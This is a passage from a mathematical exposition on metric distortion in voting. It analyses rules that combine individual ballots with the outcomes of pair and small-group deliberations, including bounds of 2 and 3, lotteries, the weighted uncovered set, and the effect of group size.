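If A wins, a voter who prefers A is no worse off than if B had won. A voter who prefers B is worse off by at most $D$, by the triangle inequality, so there could be as many as $|BA|$ losses of size $D$.

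But the pairs that supported A rule some of these losses out. In each such pair, the two members' total distance to A is no more than their total distance to B. Whatever the member who prefers B loses, the partner gains at least as much, so the pair as a whole loses nothing. There are $W_A$ of these pairs, which leaves at most $|BA| - W_A$ losses:

$$SC(A) \le SC(B) + (|BA| - W_A)\,D,$$

where $SC$ stands for social cost.

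A voter who prefers A is at least $D/2$ from B, as in the proof for majority rule. A stronger bound holds for a pair that supported A. Each member's distances to A and B add up to at least $D$, so the pair's four distances add up to at least $2D$. Because the pair rejected B, its total distance to B is at least half of this, or $D$. This is twice the bound from considering only the member who prefers A.

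Adding $D$ for each of these pairs, and $D/2$ for each of the other $|AB| - W_A$ voters who prefer A, gives

$$SC(B) \ge W_A D + (|AB|-W_A)\frac{D}{2} = \frac{|AB|+W_A}{2}\,D.$$

The remaining voters may all be exactly at B, so the proof adds nothing for them.

**The ratio.** Let $T = |AB| + W_A$ be the winner's votes plus its pair wins. Because $|AB| + |BA| = n$, the largest possible number of losses, $|BA| - W_A$, is $n - T$. Dividing one bound by the other then gives

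$$\frac{SC(A)}{SC(B)} \le 1 + \frac{(n-T)\,D}{TD/2} = \frac{2n}{T} - 1.$$

For majority rule, the ceiling was $2/p - 1$, where $p$ was the winner's share of the votes. This is the same expression, except that the winner's pair wins now count along with its votes.

The last step is to show that the winner's votes and pair wins add up to at least $2n/3$, two-thirds of the electorate. Munagala and colleagues work through the cases algebraically, but counting the points is quicker. Let $M$ be the number of pairs, which equals the number of voters on the smaller side. At $w = 1$, the points total $n + M$.

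- If $M$ is at least $n/3$, there are at least $4n/3$ points. The winner has at least half of them, which is $2n/3$.
- If $M$ is less than $n/3$, the smaller side has at most $2M$ points, which is less than $2n/3$. The larger side has more than $2n/3$ from individual votes alone, so it wins with more than $2n/3$.

Either way, the ratio is at most $2n/(2n/3) - 1 = 2$.

The ceiling is at most 2, and the actual count often makes it lower. In the five-voter example, B won with 4 points, so its cost is at most 2 × 5/4 − 1 = 1.5 times A's. In the first version of the committee, Y won with 98 points, the maximum for an option with 49 supporters, so its ceiling is 2 × 99/98 − 1, or about 1.02. Under majority rule, X had a ceiling of 2.96.

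The proof uses the averaging model only for the pairs that supported the winner, so mistakes by pairs that supported the loser don't matter as long as the winner still has more points. Mistakes in the winner's favour can make the ceiling too low. If both pairs in the five-voter example had supported A out of politeness, A would have had 5 points and a ceiling of 1, which would wrongly certify it as the best option even though its cost is 1.5 times B's.

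### Why a pair should count as one vote

The ceiling $2n/(|AB|+W_A) - 1$ doesn't contain $w$. The weight matters because it determines which option wins, and so how few votes and pair wins a winner can have. Repeating the calculation for other weights gives a worst case of

$$\max\left(1+w,\ \frac{3+w}{1+w}\right),$$

which is lowest at $w = 1$. The two expressions correspond to two opposite mistakes, as these small electorates show. In each of them A ties with B on points and wins the tie-break.

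| Weight | Worst-case ratio | An electorate that reaches or approaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | One voter just on A's side of the midpoint, one at B |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | Three voters just on A's side of the midpoint, two at B |
| 1 | 2 | Two voters just on A's side of the midpoint, one at B |
| 2 | 3 | One voter at A, three at B |

With a low weight, a majority that barely cares can defeat a minority that cares a lot. The row for 0.5 shows the five-voter example with every voter moved as far towards B as their ballot allows.

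With a high weight, a small minority can win. In the last row, the voter at A talks with one of the three at B. They care equally, so the pair may support A. If it does, A has one vote and a pair outcome worth two, against three votes for B. The other two voters at B have nobody to talk to, so the high weight adds nothing to their side.

At $w = 1$ the two risks are equal. When there are more than two options the best weight is somewhat lower.

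Keeping the individual votes in the count also matters. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* shows that, with two options, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41, if it uses only the outcomes of pairs drawn at random from the whole electorate.

Suppose 30 of 100 voters are at A and 70 are at B. A pair with one voter from each place is evenly balanced and could support either option, so assume all such pairs support A. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,415 consist of two voters at B, and the other 2,535 support A. A therefore wins, although its social cost is 70 and B's is 30. Under the matching procedure, there are only 30 conversations, and even if A wins all of them, B wins the contest by 70 points to 60.

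### Why no other rule can guarantee less

Ye proves that, under the averaging model, no deterministic rule can improve on 2 by pairing voters more cleverly, holding more conversations or counting the results differently. This holds even if the organiser sees every ballot and the outcome of every possible pair, and knows who was in each pair.

The proof compares two electorates of three voters. A is at −1 on a line and B is at 1.

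| Electorate | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Social cost of A | Social cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | at −1 | at 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mild | at 0 | at 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the firm electorate, voters 1 and 2 prefer A, both individually and as a pair. If either of them talks with voter 3, that pair's total distance is 2 to each option, so the pair may support B. In the mild electorate, voters 1 and 2 are indifferent, so they may vote for A individually and support it as a pair. If either of them talks with voter 3, that pair's total distance is 3 to A and 1 to B, so the pair supports B.

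The organiser therefore receives the same data from both electorates: two votes to one for A, and support for B from every pair that includes voter 3. A deterministic rule must pick the same winner for both. Picking A doubles the cost in the mild electorate, while picking B doubles it in the firm one.

The proof uses ties but doesn't depend on them. If voters 1 and 2 move to −0.99 in the firm electorate and to −0.01 in the mild one, every voter and every pair has a strict preference, and the two electorates still produce identical data. The social costs are 2.02 for A and 3.98 for B in the firm electorate, and the reverse in the mild one. Whichever option wins, its social cost is 1.97 times that of the other option in one of the electorates, and smaller moves bring this ratio as close to 2 as desired.

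The two electorates produce the same data because a pair's decision shows which member cares more, but not by how much. Voter 3 cares almost exactly as much as voters 1 and 2 in the firm electorate, and far more than they do in the mild one. More conversations between the same three people would give the same answers.

Oddly, the firm and mild electorates are indistinguishable only if pairs are perfectly competent. Under the random choice model, a mixed pair would support B about half the time in the firm electorate and almost always in the mild one, so an organiser with many such pairs could tell the electorates apart by counting decisions. For two options and pairs drawn at random from everyone, *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* puts the best achievable distortion under random choice at about 1.8. This is lower than any deterministic rule can guarantee with pairs that always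 weigh their members' preferences correctly.

Simply asking people how strongly they feel can also beat 2 in theory. Abbaszadeh and colleagues study ballots on which voters mark a preference as strong if their distance to the preferred option is at most $\alpha$ times their distance to the other. For two options, they prove that the distortion is at least

$$\max\left(\frac{3-\alpha}{1+\alpha},\ 1+2\alpha\right).$$

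This expression has its lowest value, about 1.83, at $\alpha \approx 0.41$. Abramowitz and colleagues found the same threshold and distortion for their yes-or-no question about strength.

So in theory, a single question on the ballot gives a better guarantee (1.83) than any number of conversations between pairs (2). But all voters have to apply the same threshold and mark every preference that meets it. If voters may leave a strong preference unmarked, Abbaszadeh and colleagues note, the best guarantee goes back to 3. Pairs need no common threshold, since each compares only its own two members. That advantage seems to justify the slightly weaker guarantee, at least if one believes that pairs make the comparison well.

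### Letting chance decide

The proof that no rule can have a distortion below 2 relies on the rule having to name the same winner for both electorates. A rule that draws the winner by lottery can instead give each option a chance of winning. Its distortion compares the winner's expected social cost with the social cost of the best option.

Lotteries help even when voters don't talk to each other. In *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, Anshelevich and Postl (2015) proved that with two options no lottery can guarantee less than 2, and that a simple lottery achieves 2 by giving each option a chance proportional to the square of its number of votes. A 50–49 vote gives the options chances of 51% and 49%, while an option with 90 votes out of 100 has a chance of almost 99%.

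The reason for squaring is that electing a less popular option can be a worse mistake. If B is best and A has a share $p$ of the votes, electing A adds at most $2(1-p)/p$ times B's cost. Multiplying this by A's chance of winning gives an expected addition of at most

$$\frac{2(1-p)}{p}\times\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2},$$

which is never more than 1. Drawing one ballot at random, which gives each option a chance proportional to its votes, is less cautious. Anshelevich and Postl show that its distortion can be as high as $3 - 2/n$.

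With pair outcomes, the lower limit for lotteries falls to 1.5. If a lottery elects A with probability $p$, then $p$ must be the same for the firm and mild electorates because their data are identical. In the firm electorate, A is best and B has a ratio of 2, so the expected ratio is $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$. In the mild electorate, the ratios are reversed, so it is $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. The two expected ratios add up to 3, so at least one is 1.5 or more, and both are 1.5 when $p = 1/2$.

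Ye describes a lottery that comes close to this. The organiser holds the conversations and adds up the points at $w = 1$, then elects A with probability

$$\frac{\text{score}(AB)^k}{\text{score}(AB)^k+\text{score}(BA)^k}.$$

This *power-of-k* lottery extends squaring the votes. When B is best, the expected addition to the cost is A's chance of winning times $2(|BA|-W_A)/(|AB|+W_A)$, where the ratio comes from the proof of 2.

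The choice of $k$ is a compromise. At $k = 1$, a tiny minority that wins all its conversations is too likely to impose a much worse option, and the bound on the distortion rises to 3. As $k$ grows, the lottery almost always elects the option with more points, and the bound approaches 2, the same as for the deterministic rule. Ye finds numerically that the best value is about 2.84, which gives a distortion of about 1.523. Cubing the scores is easier to explain to the public and gives about 1.53.

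The gap between 1.5 and 1.523 exists almost entirely because the limit of 1.5 is too low. An example with seven voters gives a higher limit. Five of them take the positions of voters 1 and 2, and two take the position of voter 3, so the two electorates again produce identical data. In the firm version the social costs are 4 for A and 10 for B, so electing B multiplies the cost by 2.5. In the mild version they are 9 and 5, so electing A multiplies it by 1.8. The best lottery elects A with probability 15/23, which makes the expected ratio $1 + 12/23$, or about 1.522, in both versions. Therefore no other lottery can improve on Ye's by more than about 0.001.

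It is less clear whether anyone should use it. In the five-voter example, B beats A by 4 points to 3. Cubing the scores gives B a 64/91 chance of winning, or about 70%, so A wins about 30% of the time even though B is the better option. The deterministic procedure always elects B.

The guarantee is also an average over draws, and a single draw can do much worse than 2. With 99 voters at A and one at B, B can have at most 2 points against 99. The power-of-k lottery would elect B only about once in 65,000 draws, but the social cost would then be 99 times the lowest possible. A committee that makes hundreds of small decisions might accept such a lottery for its better average. A town choosing the site of its only hospital is probably better off with the deterministic rule, whose ceiling of 2 applies to every outcome.

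## Choosing a winner among several options

With two options, the one with more points wins. With more than two, the organiser repeats the matching and the conversations for every pair of options and records each option's share of the points, $f$, against each of the others. These shares can form cycles, as majorities can, so the method still needs a rule for choosing a winner from them.

### Counting wins

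The most familiar rule is Copeland, which elects the option that beats the most others. Munagala and colleagues prove that if a pair outcome counts as much as a vote ($w = 1$), this rule has distortion exactly 4, compared with 5 when only ballots are used.

The upper bound follows from the earlier argument that a Copeland winner is at most two wins away from the best option. At $w = 1$ each win limits the loss to a factor of 2, so two wins in a row limit it to a factor of 4.

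A small example shows where the improvement on 5 comes from. Put A at 0, B at 2 and C at 4 on a line, with one voter at 2 and another at 3. Suppose the voter at 2, who is equally far from A and C, ranks A above C, and the voter at 3, who is equally far from B and C, ranks C above B. Then A ties with C, C ties with B, and B beats A by 2 to 0. If A is given the win over C, and C the win over B, every option has one win and a tie-break may elect A, whose social cost is 5, compared with 1 for B.

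Conversations prevent this. The two voters' total distance is 1 to B, 3 to C and 5 to A, so as a pair they support B over C and C over A. B now wins both its contests.

Another arrangement that still causes problems has A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, with two voters at B and one at C. The voters at B are equally far from A and C, and their ballots favour A over C.

| Contest | Votes | What the pair supports | Points |
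|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 2–1 | C (total distance 1, against 3 to A) | 2–2 |
| C against B | 1–2 | A tie (total distance 1 to each), counted for C | 2–2 |
| B against A | 3–0 | Nobody disagrees, so no pair | 3–0 |

If one tied contest goes to A and the other to C, each option again has one win, and A may be elected with a social cost of 4, against 1 for B. With ballots alone, multiplying the two factors overstates the worst case, but here the worst case is exactly their product, 2 × 2.

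### The weighted uncovered set

The trouble in both examples is a chain of two contests that A and C barely win. Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, proposed a rule that demands one strong win in such a chain and is more lenient elsewhere. The organiser chooses a threshold $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. Option A belongs to the *weighted uncovered set* if it passes at least one of two tests against every rival B:

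- **Direct:** $f(AB) \ge 1-\lambda$.
- **Through an intermediate:** some third option C has $f(AC) \ge 1-\lambda$ and $f(CB) \ge \lambda$.

The rule elects a member of this set. At $\lambda = 1/2$, both tests require at least half the points in every comparison, and every Copeland winner passes. At $\lambda = 0.618$, an option can pass the direct test with 38.2% of the points, but in the indirect test the intermediate option needs 61.8% against the rival.

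Suppose A gets 30% against B and 45% against C, while C gets 70% against B. At $\lambda = 0.618$, A passes directly against C. It fails directly against B but passes through C, so A is in the set. C is also in the set because it passes directly against both rivals. B is not, because it fails directly against C with only 30%, and it fails through A because A gets only 45% against C. A is therefore in the set even though it lost heavily to B and C beat both of the others.

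The set always has at least one member. If it had none, every option would fail both tests against some rival. Because the list is finite, moving repeatedly from an option to such a rival would eventually lead back to an earlier option, forming a cycle in which each option fails both tests against the next.

Pick any option S on that cycle. Its share against the option just after it is below $1-\lambda$, because S fails directly there. Its share against the option just before it is above $\lambda$, because that option fails directly against S. So somewhere on the cycle, S's share rises from at most $\lambda$ against one option, P, to more than $\lambda$ against the next, Q. Then P has at least $1-\lambda$ against S, and S has more than $\lambda$ against Q, so P passes against Q through S. This contradicts the assumption that P fails against Q.

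This argument uses only the fact that the two shares in a contest add up to 1, so it works for shares that include pair outcomes as well as for plain vote shares.

The set is also convenient when options arrive late. *Stay or Switch?* (2026) studies rules that either keep the current winner or switch to the new option each time one is added. If adding an option disqualifies the current winner, the new option always qualifies. An organiser can therefore start with one option, add the others one at a time, and always have a qualifying winner.

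Without conversations, raising $\lambda$ worsens the guarantee for options that qualify directly and improves it for those that qualify through an intermediate. An option that qualifies directly may have only $1-\lambda$ of the votes, so its cost can be up to $2/(1-\lambda) - 1$ times its rival's. An option that qualifies through an intermediate can have $1 + 2/\lambda$ times its rival's cost. These ratios are 3 and 5 at $\lambda = 1/2$, and both equal $2+\sqrt5$, or about 4.236, at $\lambda = (\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.618$. Munagala and Wang prove that this is the rule's distortion at that threshold and that no other threshold gives a lower one.

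### Adding pair outcomes

The main theorem of Munagala and colleagues combines this rule with the conversations. If the organiser sets

$$\lambda = \frac{3-\sqrt3}{2} \approx 0.634, \qquad w = \sqrt3-1 \approx 0.732,$$

the method has distortion 3 for any number of options. An option can now pass directly with about 36.6% of the points.

These odd-looking numbers have a simple effect. Suppose A has a share $a$ of the votes against C, with $a$ at most one half, and wins pairs amounting to a share $W$ of the electorate. A then has $a + wW$ points out of $1 + wa$. With the values above, the condition $f(AC) \ge 1-\lambda$ simplifies to

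$$a + W \ge \tfrac12.$$

An option passes directly when its votes and its pair wins, each counted once, add up to at least half the electorate. An option with more than half the votes passes automatically.

This settles the direct test. For two options, the cost ratio was at most $2n/T - 1$, where $T$ is an option's votes plus its pair wins. The proof didn't require the option to win the contest, so the bound applies here too. With $T$ at least $n/2$, the ratio is at most 3.

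The indirect test is much harder. By the same argument, A has at most 3 times the cost of C. C has at least 63.4% of the points against B, so C's votes and pair wins add up to at least three-quarters of the electorate. This means C has at most 5/3 times the cost of B. Multiplying the two bounds shows only that A has at most 5 times the cost of B, well above the promised bound of 3.

The product is too pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible set of voters separately for each contest. The same voters take part in both, and if they are arranged to make A as bad as possible compared with C, then C can't be much worse than B. Getting from 5 to 3 requires a proof that considers each voter in both contests at once.

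### Following the voters through both contests

Only three options matter to the proof: the winner A, the best option B, and the intermediate C through which A qualified. If A qualified directly, the proof places C where B is, so that C can stand in for B. Any other options on the list affect neither contest.

The next step describes each voter $v$ by three numbers instead of three distances:

$$X(v) = d(v,C)-d(v,A), \qquad Y(v) = d(v,B)-d(v,C), \qquad Z(v) = d(v,C).$$

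For each voter, $X$ is how much they prefer A to C, and $Y$ is how much they prefer C to B. Each is negative if the preference is reversed. The contest between A and C depends only on $X$. A voter supports A if $X$ is positive, and a pair supports A if the sum of its members' $X$ values is positive. The contest between C and B depends only on $Y$ in the same way.

The distances to A and B are $Z - X$ and $Z + Y$. So the claim that A costs at most 3 times as much as B is the same as the claim that

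$$X + 3Y + 2Z,$$

added up over all voters, is never negative. The rest of the proof looks for the electorate that makes this sum as low as possible.

An example with two voters is enough to show what happens. Options A, B and C are at positions 0, 1 and 2, with one voter at B and one at C.

| Voter | X | Y | Z | X + 3Y + 2Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At B | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| At C | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

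The sum is exactly 0. A's social cost is 3 and B's is 1.

**Making Z as small as possible.** For given values of $X$ and $Y$, the sum is lowest when every $Z$ is as small as the triangle inequality allows. In the example, the voter at C is 2 closer to C than to A, so A and C must be at least 2 apart. Every voter's distances to A and C must then add up to at least 2, which puts a floor under $Z$. The contests between B and C and between A and B give two similar floors. Altogether, the smallest possible value is

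$$Z(v) = \tfrac12\max\{\,\|X\|+X(v),\ \ \|Y\|-Y(v),\ \ \|X+Y\|+X(v)-Y(v)\,\},$$

where $\|X\|$ is the largest size of $X$ for any voter, ignoring its sign, and the other two terms work the same way. The unknown space of voters and options has now disappeared from the problem. Only the values of $X$ and $Y$ remain.

**Pairing high X with low Y.** The contest between A and C depends on the list of $X$ values, and the contest between C and B on the list of $Y$ values. Neither contest depends on which $X$ and $Y$ belong to the same voter, so the proof can reshuffle the pairs to find the worst combination.

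The formula requires a large $Z$ for any voter with a high $X$ or a low $Y$. One voter with both needs only one large $Z$, while two voters with one each need two. The sum of the $Z$ values is therefore lowest when the highest $X$ is paired with the lowest $Y$, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. In mathematical terms, the smallest possible $Z$ is *supermodular* in $X$ and $Y$.

The two-voter example already has this pattern. If its voters exchange their $Y$ values, each needs a $Z$ of 1. This corresponds to placing A at 0, C at 2, B at 3, and the voters at 1 and 3. The same lists of $X$ and $Y$ values now give A a cost of 4 and B a cost of 2, so the ratio falls from 3 to 2.

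The proof assumes the maximum matching that gives A the most wins against C, and the one that gives C the most wins against B. If A cannot be too costly with these matchings, it cannot be too costly with any others.

The proof then lowers every voter's $X$ by the same amount until A's share against C drops to exactly $1-\lambda$, and does the same with $Y$ until C's share against B is exactly $\lambda$. Neither change can raise the sum, so it is enough to study electorates that only just meet both conditions. In these, A's votes and pair wins against C total exactly half the electorate, and so do B's against C.

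**Averaging similar voters.** We line the voters up from the highest $X$ and lowest $Y$ to the lowest $X$ and highest $Y$. Each contest cuts this line at a few points, where votes change sides or where pairs start to win or lose. Together, the cuts divide it into nine blocks if A has no more votes against C than B has, and seven otherwise.

All voters in a block play the same part in both contests, so the proof replaces each of them with a copy of the block's average. This does not change the votes or the pair outcomes that the proof needs. It also cannot increase the total of $Z$, because $Z$ is the maximum of several expressions, and the maximum of averages is at most the average of the maximums. The replacement reduces an electorate of any size to at most nine kinds of voter.

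**Checking six corners.** What remains is to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,(X_i + 3Y_i + 2Z_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of voters in block $i$. This is a *bilinear* program: it multiplies block sizes by voters' values, but it becomes an ordinary linear problem as soon as either set of numbers is fixed. The conditions on the sizes also have nothing to do with the conditions on the values.

For any fixed values, the minimum therefore lies at a corner of the region of permitted sizes. The nine-block and seven-block cases each have a triangular region, so there are six corners in total. At each corner the sizes are known numbers, such as a quarter or a half, which leaves only a small linear program in $X$, $Y$ and $Z$.

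Munagala and colleagues settle each of these with a *dual certificate*, a list of inequalities that add up to the desired result. One corner has just two blocks, each containing half the voters, like the two-voter example. Write $M$ for $\|X+Y\|$. Its certificate, multiplied by two to avoid fractions, is:

- $M + X_2 + Y_2 \ge 0$, because $M$ is at least as large as any voter's $X+Y$, ignoring the sign.
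- $2Z_1 - M - X_1 + Y_1 \ge 0$, which is the last of the three floors under $Z$.
- $2Z_2 \ge 0$, because distances are never negative.
- $2(Y_1 + Y_2) \ge 0$, because pairs with one member from each block support C over B.
- $2X_1 \ge 0$, because block 1 votes for A over C.

Adding the five lines cancels $M$ and leaves $X_1 + X_2 + 3(Y_1+Y_2) + 2(Z_1+Z_2)$ on the left-hand side. So the sum cannot be negative, and A's cost is at most 3 times B's. In the two-voter example, all five lines equal zero, which is why the ratio there reaches 3. The certificates for the other five corners are longer, but a reader can check them all by hand.

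### Why no other settings do better

Munagala and colleagues use three bad electorates to show that no other choice of $\lambda$ and $w$ brings the distortion below 3. Let $b$ be the share of the direct vote against C that A needs to pass if it wins no conversations, and let $a$ be the smaller share it needs if it wins all of them. Both depend on $\lambda$ and $w$.

| Positions of the options | Positions of the voters | Cost of A ÷ cost of B | At most 3 only if |
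|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C at 0, 1, 2 on a line | $b$ at B, the rest at C | $\frac{2-b}{1-b}$ | $b \le 1/2$ |
| A at 0, B and C both at 1 | $a$ at A, the rest at B | $\frac{1-a}{a}$ | $a \ge 1/4$ |
| A, B, C all 2 apart | $a$ at B; $b-a$ at distance 1 from every option; the rest at distance 3 from A and 1 from B and C | $\frac{3-2b+a}{1-a}$ | $b \ge 2a$ |

The three conditions require $a = 1/4$ and $b = 1/2$. Since $a$ is at least 1/4, $b$ must be at least 1/2, and it must also be at most 1/2.

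An option that has a quarter of the votes and wins every pair has a share of $(1+w)/(4+w)$, and one that has half the votes and wins no pairs has a share of $1/(2+w)$. Both shares must equal $1-\lambda$. Setting them equal gives $w^2 + 2w - 2 = 0$, whose positive solution is $w = \sqrt3 - 1$, and this determines $\lambda$. With these values of $w$ and $\lambda$, all three electorates give a ratio of exactly 3.

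The arrangement on a line is the easiest to check. Suppose there are 50 voters at B and 50 at C. In the contest between A and C, the voters at B are indifferent but vote for A. Each of the 50 pairs has a total distance of 3 to A and 1 to C, so every pair supports C. A gets 50 points and C gets 50 + 50 × 0.732 = 86.6. A's share is 50/136.6, or 36.6%, which is just enough.

In the contest between C and B, every pair's total distance is 1 to both options. If all these ties go to C, C gets 86.6 points to B's 50. This share of 63.4% is also just enough, so A qualifies through C. The average distance from a voter is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 for A and ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 for B.

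The result doesn't depend on voters or pairs being exactly indifferent. If A moves to 0.03 and the voters at B move to 1.01, every vote and pair outcome used above becomes a strict preference, the points stay the same, and A's total distance from the voters is still 2.98 times that of the best option. The result also doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of partners, since the three electorates give the same ratios under every maximum matching.

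The three electorates also show why a pair should count for less than a vote here, even though the best weight for two options was 1. An option no longer has to win a contest to pass, so if pair wins have a large weight, it can pass with fewer votes. At $w = 1$ and the same $\lambda$, A could pass against C with 22.4% of the votes by winning every conversation, instead of 25%. The ratio in the second arrangement would rise to 3.46. Adjusting $\lambda$ lowers the worst of the three ratios a little, but at $w = 1$ no threshold gets it below $1+\sqrt5$, or about 3.24.

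Too low a weight makes the triangular arrangement worse, because the conversations then expose too little of A's weakness. At $w = 0.5$ and the same $\lambda$, its ratio is 3.30.

### When several options qualify

The weighted uncovered set can contain several options, and the theorem gives the same guarantee for each. Ye assumes that some fixed tie-breaking rule picks one, which is enough for the proof. In practice, a carelessly chosen rule can produce results that would be hard to defend in public.

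With two options, both qualify whenever the split of the points is closer than 63.4% to 36.6%. In the earlier example with five voters, A has 3 points and B has 2 + 2 × 0.732 = 3.464. A's share is 3/6.464, or about 46.4%, so both qualify, and an alphabetical tie-break would elect A, whose cost is 1.5 times B's. Comparing points directly would elect B. Choosing from the set of qualifying options also weakens the guarantee from 2 to 3. An organiser with only two options should therefore set $w = 1$ and elect the one with more points.

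With more options, the tie-break can make a worse choice. In the electorate of 100 voters above, A still qualifies even though every voter prefers B to A. Before applying the rule, it seems sensible to remove any option if all voters prefer the same rival to it. The guarantee still holds because a rival that everybody prefers cannot have a higher social cost. At least one best option therefore always stays on the list, and the theorem applies to the shorter list too.

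Options with some support can still tie. The organiser could compute the ceiling $2n/T - 1$ for each qualifying option against each rival and elect the one whose highest ceiling is lowest. In the earlier example, where A had 45% against C and C beat both its rivals, suppose the shares came from ballots alone. C's highest ceiling is 2/0.55 − 1 = 2.64, against A. A's ceiling against C is already 2/0.45 − 1 = 3.44, so C would win, as most people would expect. The organiser should publish any tie-break before the first conversation, because afterwards everyone can work out whom it helps.

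### Between 2 and 3

The guarantee of 3 is a limited advance, because rules that use full rankings already achieve it without any conversations. The theorem matters most where ranking the whole list is too much to ask of voters, and even there the gain depends on the number of options. Munagala and Wang note that the *ranked pairs* rule, which needs only vote shares, has distortion 3 as long as no majority cycle involves more than four options. The rule accepts head-to-head results in order from the most lopsided to the closest, skips any that would complete a cycle, and elects the option that comes out on top. A town choosing among four sites can therefore get the same worst-case guarantee from ordinary head-to-head votes. Conversations do help with long lists, because no deterministic tournament rule can guarantee 3 from votes alone.

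No deterministic rule can guarantee less than 2 from votes and pair outcomes, but the proof of this used only two options. Nobody knows whether more options make the problem harder, or whether some rule gets below 3. The three bad electorates show only that the weighted uncovered set cannot get below 3 when it uses shares computed in this way.

Feeding pair outcomes into a different tournament rule might lower the distortion further. On votes alone, the rules of Charikar and colleagues and of Lin and Wang have better guarantees than the weighted uncovered set. An improvement is hard to prove because the argument above relies on having only three options to follow, and those rules compare options through more than one intermediate. Munagala and colleagues list this extension as an open question.

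Another possibility is to replace tournament rules with rules that use each voter's ranking and which two voters made each joint choice. Ye tried adding pair outcomes to the argument that first established a distortion of 3 for full rankings, but the gap between 2 and 3 remained.

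## Choosing the size of groups and the number of conversations

The averaging model also allows conversations among three or more voters, who compare two options and support the one with the smaller total distance to them. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, the organiser draws groups of $k$ voters at random from the whole electorate and asks each group which of two options it supports. An option wins a head-to-head contest if at least half the groups support it, and the Copeland rule then picks the overall winner.

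The table gives the distortion that Goel and colleagues prove for this design, alongside a lower bound for any deterministic rule that uses only the groups' answers.

| Group size | Averaging: Copeland | Averaging: limit for any rule | Random choice: Copeland | Random choice: limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.414 | 2.414 | 3.35 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 1.51 |
| 4 | no separate figure | no separate figure | 1.91 | 1.37 |
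| Large $k$ | $1 + O(1/k)$ | $1 + \Omega(1/k)$ | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |

Under averaging, groups of three bring the distortion below 3, the lowest any deterministic rule can guarantee from rankings alone. They also do slightly better than matched pairs.

In the random choice model, chance affects the groups' answers, so the fair comparison is with lotteries. When Goel and colleagues did this work, the best known lottery had a distortion of about 2.74, and groups of three did better. The more recent lottery of Cai and colleagues, with a distortion of 2.1248, does better than groups of three. Groups of four do better than any lottery based on rankings, because no such lottery can have a distortion below 2.11.

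### The average voter and the middle group

Suppose B is better than A, and we count each voter's strength of preference as positive if they prefer B and negative if they prefer A. The average over all voters is then positive, because it equals how much farther voters are from A than from B on average, divided by the distance between A and B.

Each group in the contest follows the average of its own members rather than this overall average, and A wins if the group average is zero or less in at least half the groups. So A wins by mistake when the median group average is at most zero but the overall average is above zero. Goel and colleagues write $\theta_k$ for the largest overall average at which this mistake is possible in groups of $k$.

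This number limits the damage from a wrong result. Let A and B be 1 apart, and let the mean strength be $\theta$. A then costs $\theta$ more per voter than B. By the triangle inequality, a voter with strength $s$ is at least $(1-s)/2$ from B, so B costs at least $(1-\theta)/2$ per voter. The ratio is therefore at most

$$1+\frac{\theta}{(1-\theta)/2}=\frac{1+\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

For single voters $\theta_1$ is 1/2, which gives the familiar ratio of 3. For pairs $\theta_2 = \sqrt2-1$, about 0.414, and the ratio is 2.414. For groups of three $\theta_3$ is about 0.25, and the ratio is 5/3. A Copeland winner may not beat the best option directly, but only beat another option that does, so the general bound is the square of the ratio. The square is 2.78 for groups of three and 5.83 for pairs, but analyzing the two contests together lowers the bound for pairs to 4.414.

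Three small electorates show where the values of $\theta_k$ come from. The last four columns give the share of random groups that support A, the worse option, if every tie goes to A.

| Electorate | Mean strength for B | Single voters | Pairs | Threes | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half prefer B with strength 1, half barely prefer A | 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 70% prefer B with strength 1, 30% prefer A with strength 1 | 0.40 | 30% | 51% | 22% | 16% |
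| Half prefer B with strength 1, half prefer A with strength 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 19% |

In the top row, single ballots go wrong because half the voters barely care. A pair chooses B if at least one member firmly supports B, so A gets only the pairs in which both members barely care.

The middle row shows the earlier example of 30 voters at A and 70 at B, where every mixed pair ties. Adding a third member breaks the tie, usually in favour of B.

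Groups of three do badly in the bottom row because two half-hearted supporters of A exactly balance one firm supporter of B. In a group of five, three half-hearted supporters of A total 1.5 and lose to two firm supporters of B, who total 2, so A needs four of the five to win.

An electorate that misleads groups of one size tends to mislead larger groups much less. The distribution of the average of many independent draws approaches a bell curve, which is symmetric, so its mean and median coincide. A distribution's median is never more than one standard deviation from its mean, which gives $\theta_k \le 1/\sqrt{k}$. Goel and colleagues improve this bound to a multiple of $1/k$ with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of such an average can be from a bell curve.

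The multiple is large, however, so their bound alone guarantees a distortion below 3 only for groups of about 33 or more. They therefore calculated the distortion for groups of two and three separately. For pairs, they first show that the worst electorate contains only strengths of −1, 0 and 1. If more voters have some strength $a$ than $-a$, moving both sets of voters outwards raises the mean, and otherwise moving both inwards does not lower it. Neither move reduces A's share of the pairs. That leaves two unknown proportions, and the worst case has 70.7% of voters at strength 1 and the rest at −1.

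Goel and colleagues conjecture that, for every group size, the worst electorate has only two kinds of voters, arranged much as in the table. If they are right, the squared ratio is about 2.54 for groups of four and 1.96 for groups of five. A fourth member would then add little under averaging, because even-sized groups can tie. For groups of odd size $k$, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below $1 + 2/k$ from the groups' answers, so guaranteeing 1.1 requires groups of about 20.

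Larger groups help only to the extent that their members weigh strength of preference. Suppose 71% of voters prefer A with strength 0.17 and 29% prefer B with strength 1. B is better because its total strength of support is more than twice as large. But if influence in a discussion follows the square root of strength, the two sides have equal influence, and no group size favors B. Goel and colleagues find that in this variant the bound for groups of three rises to 2.98 and approaches 2, not 1, as groups grow.

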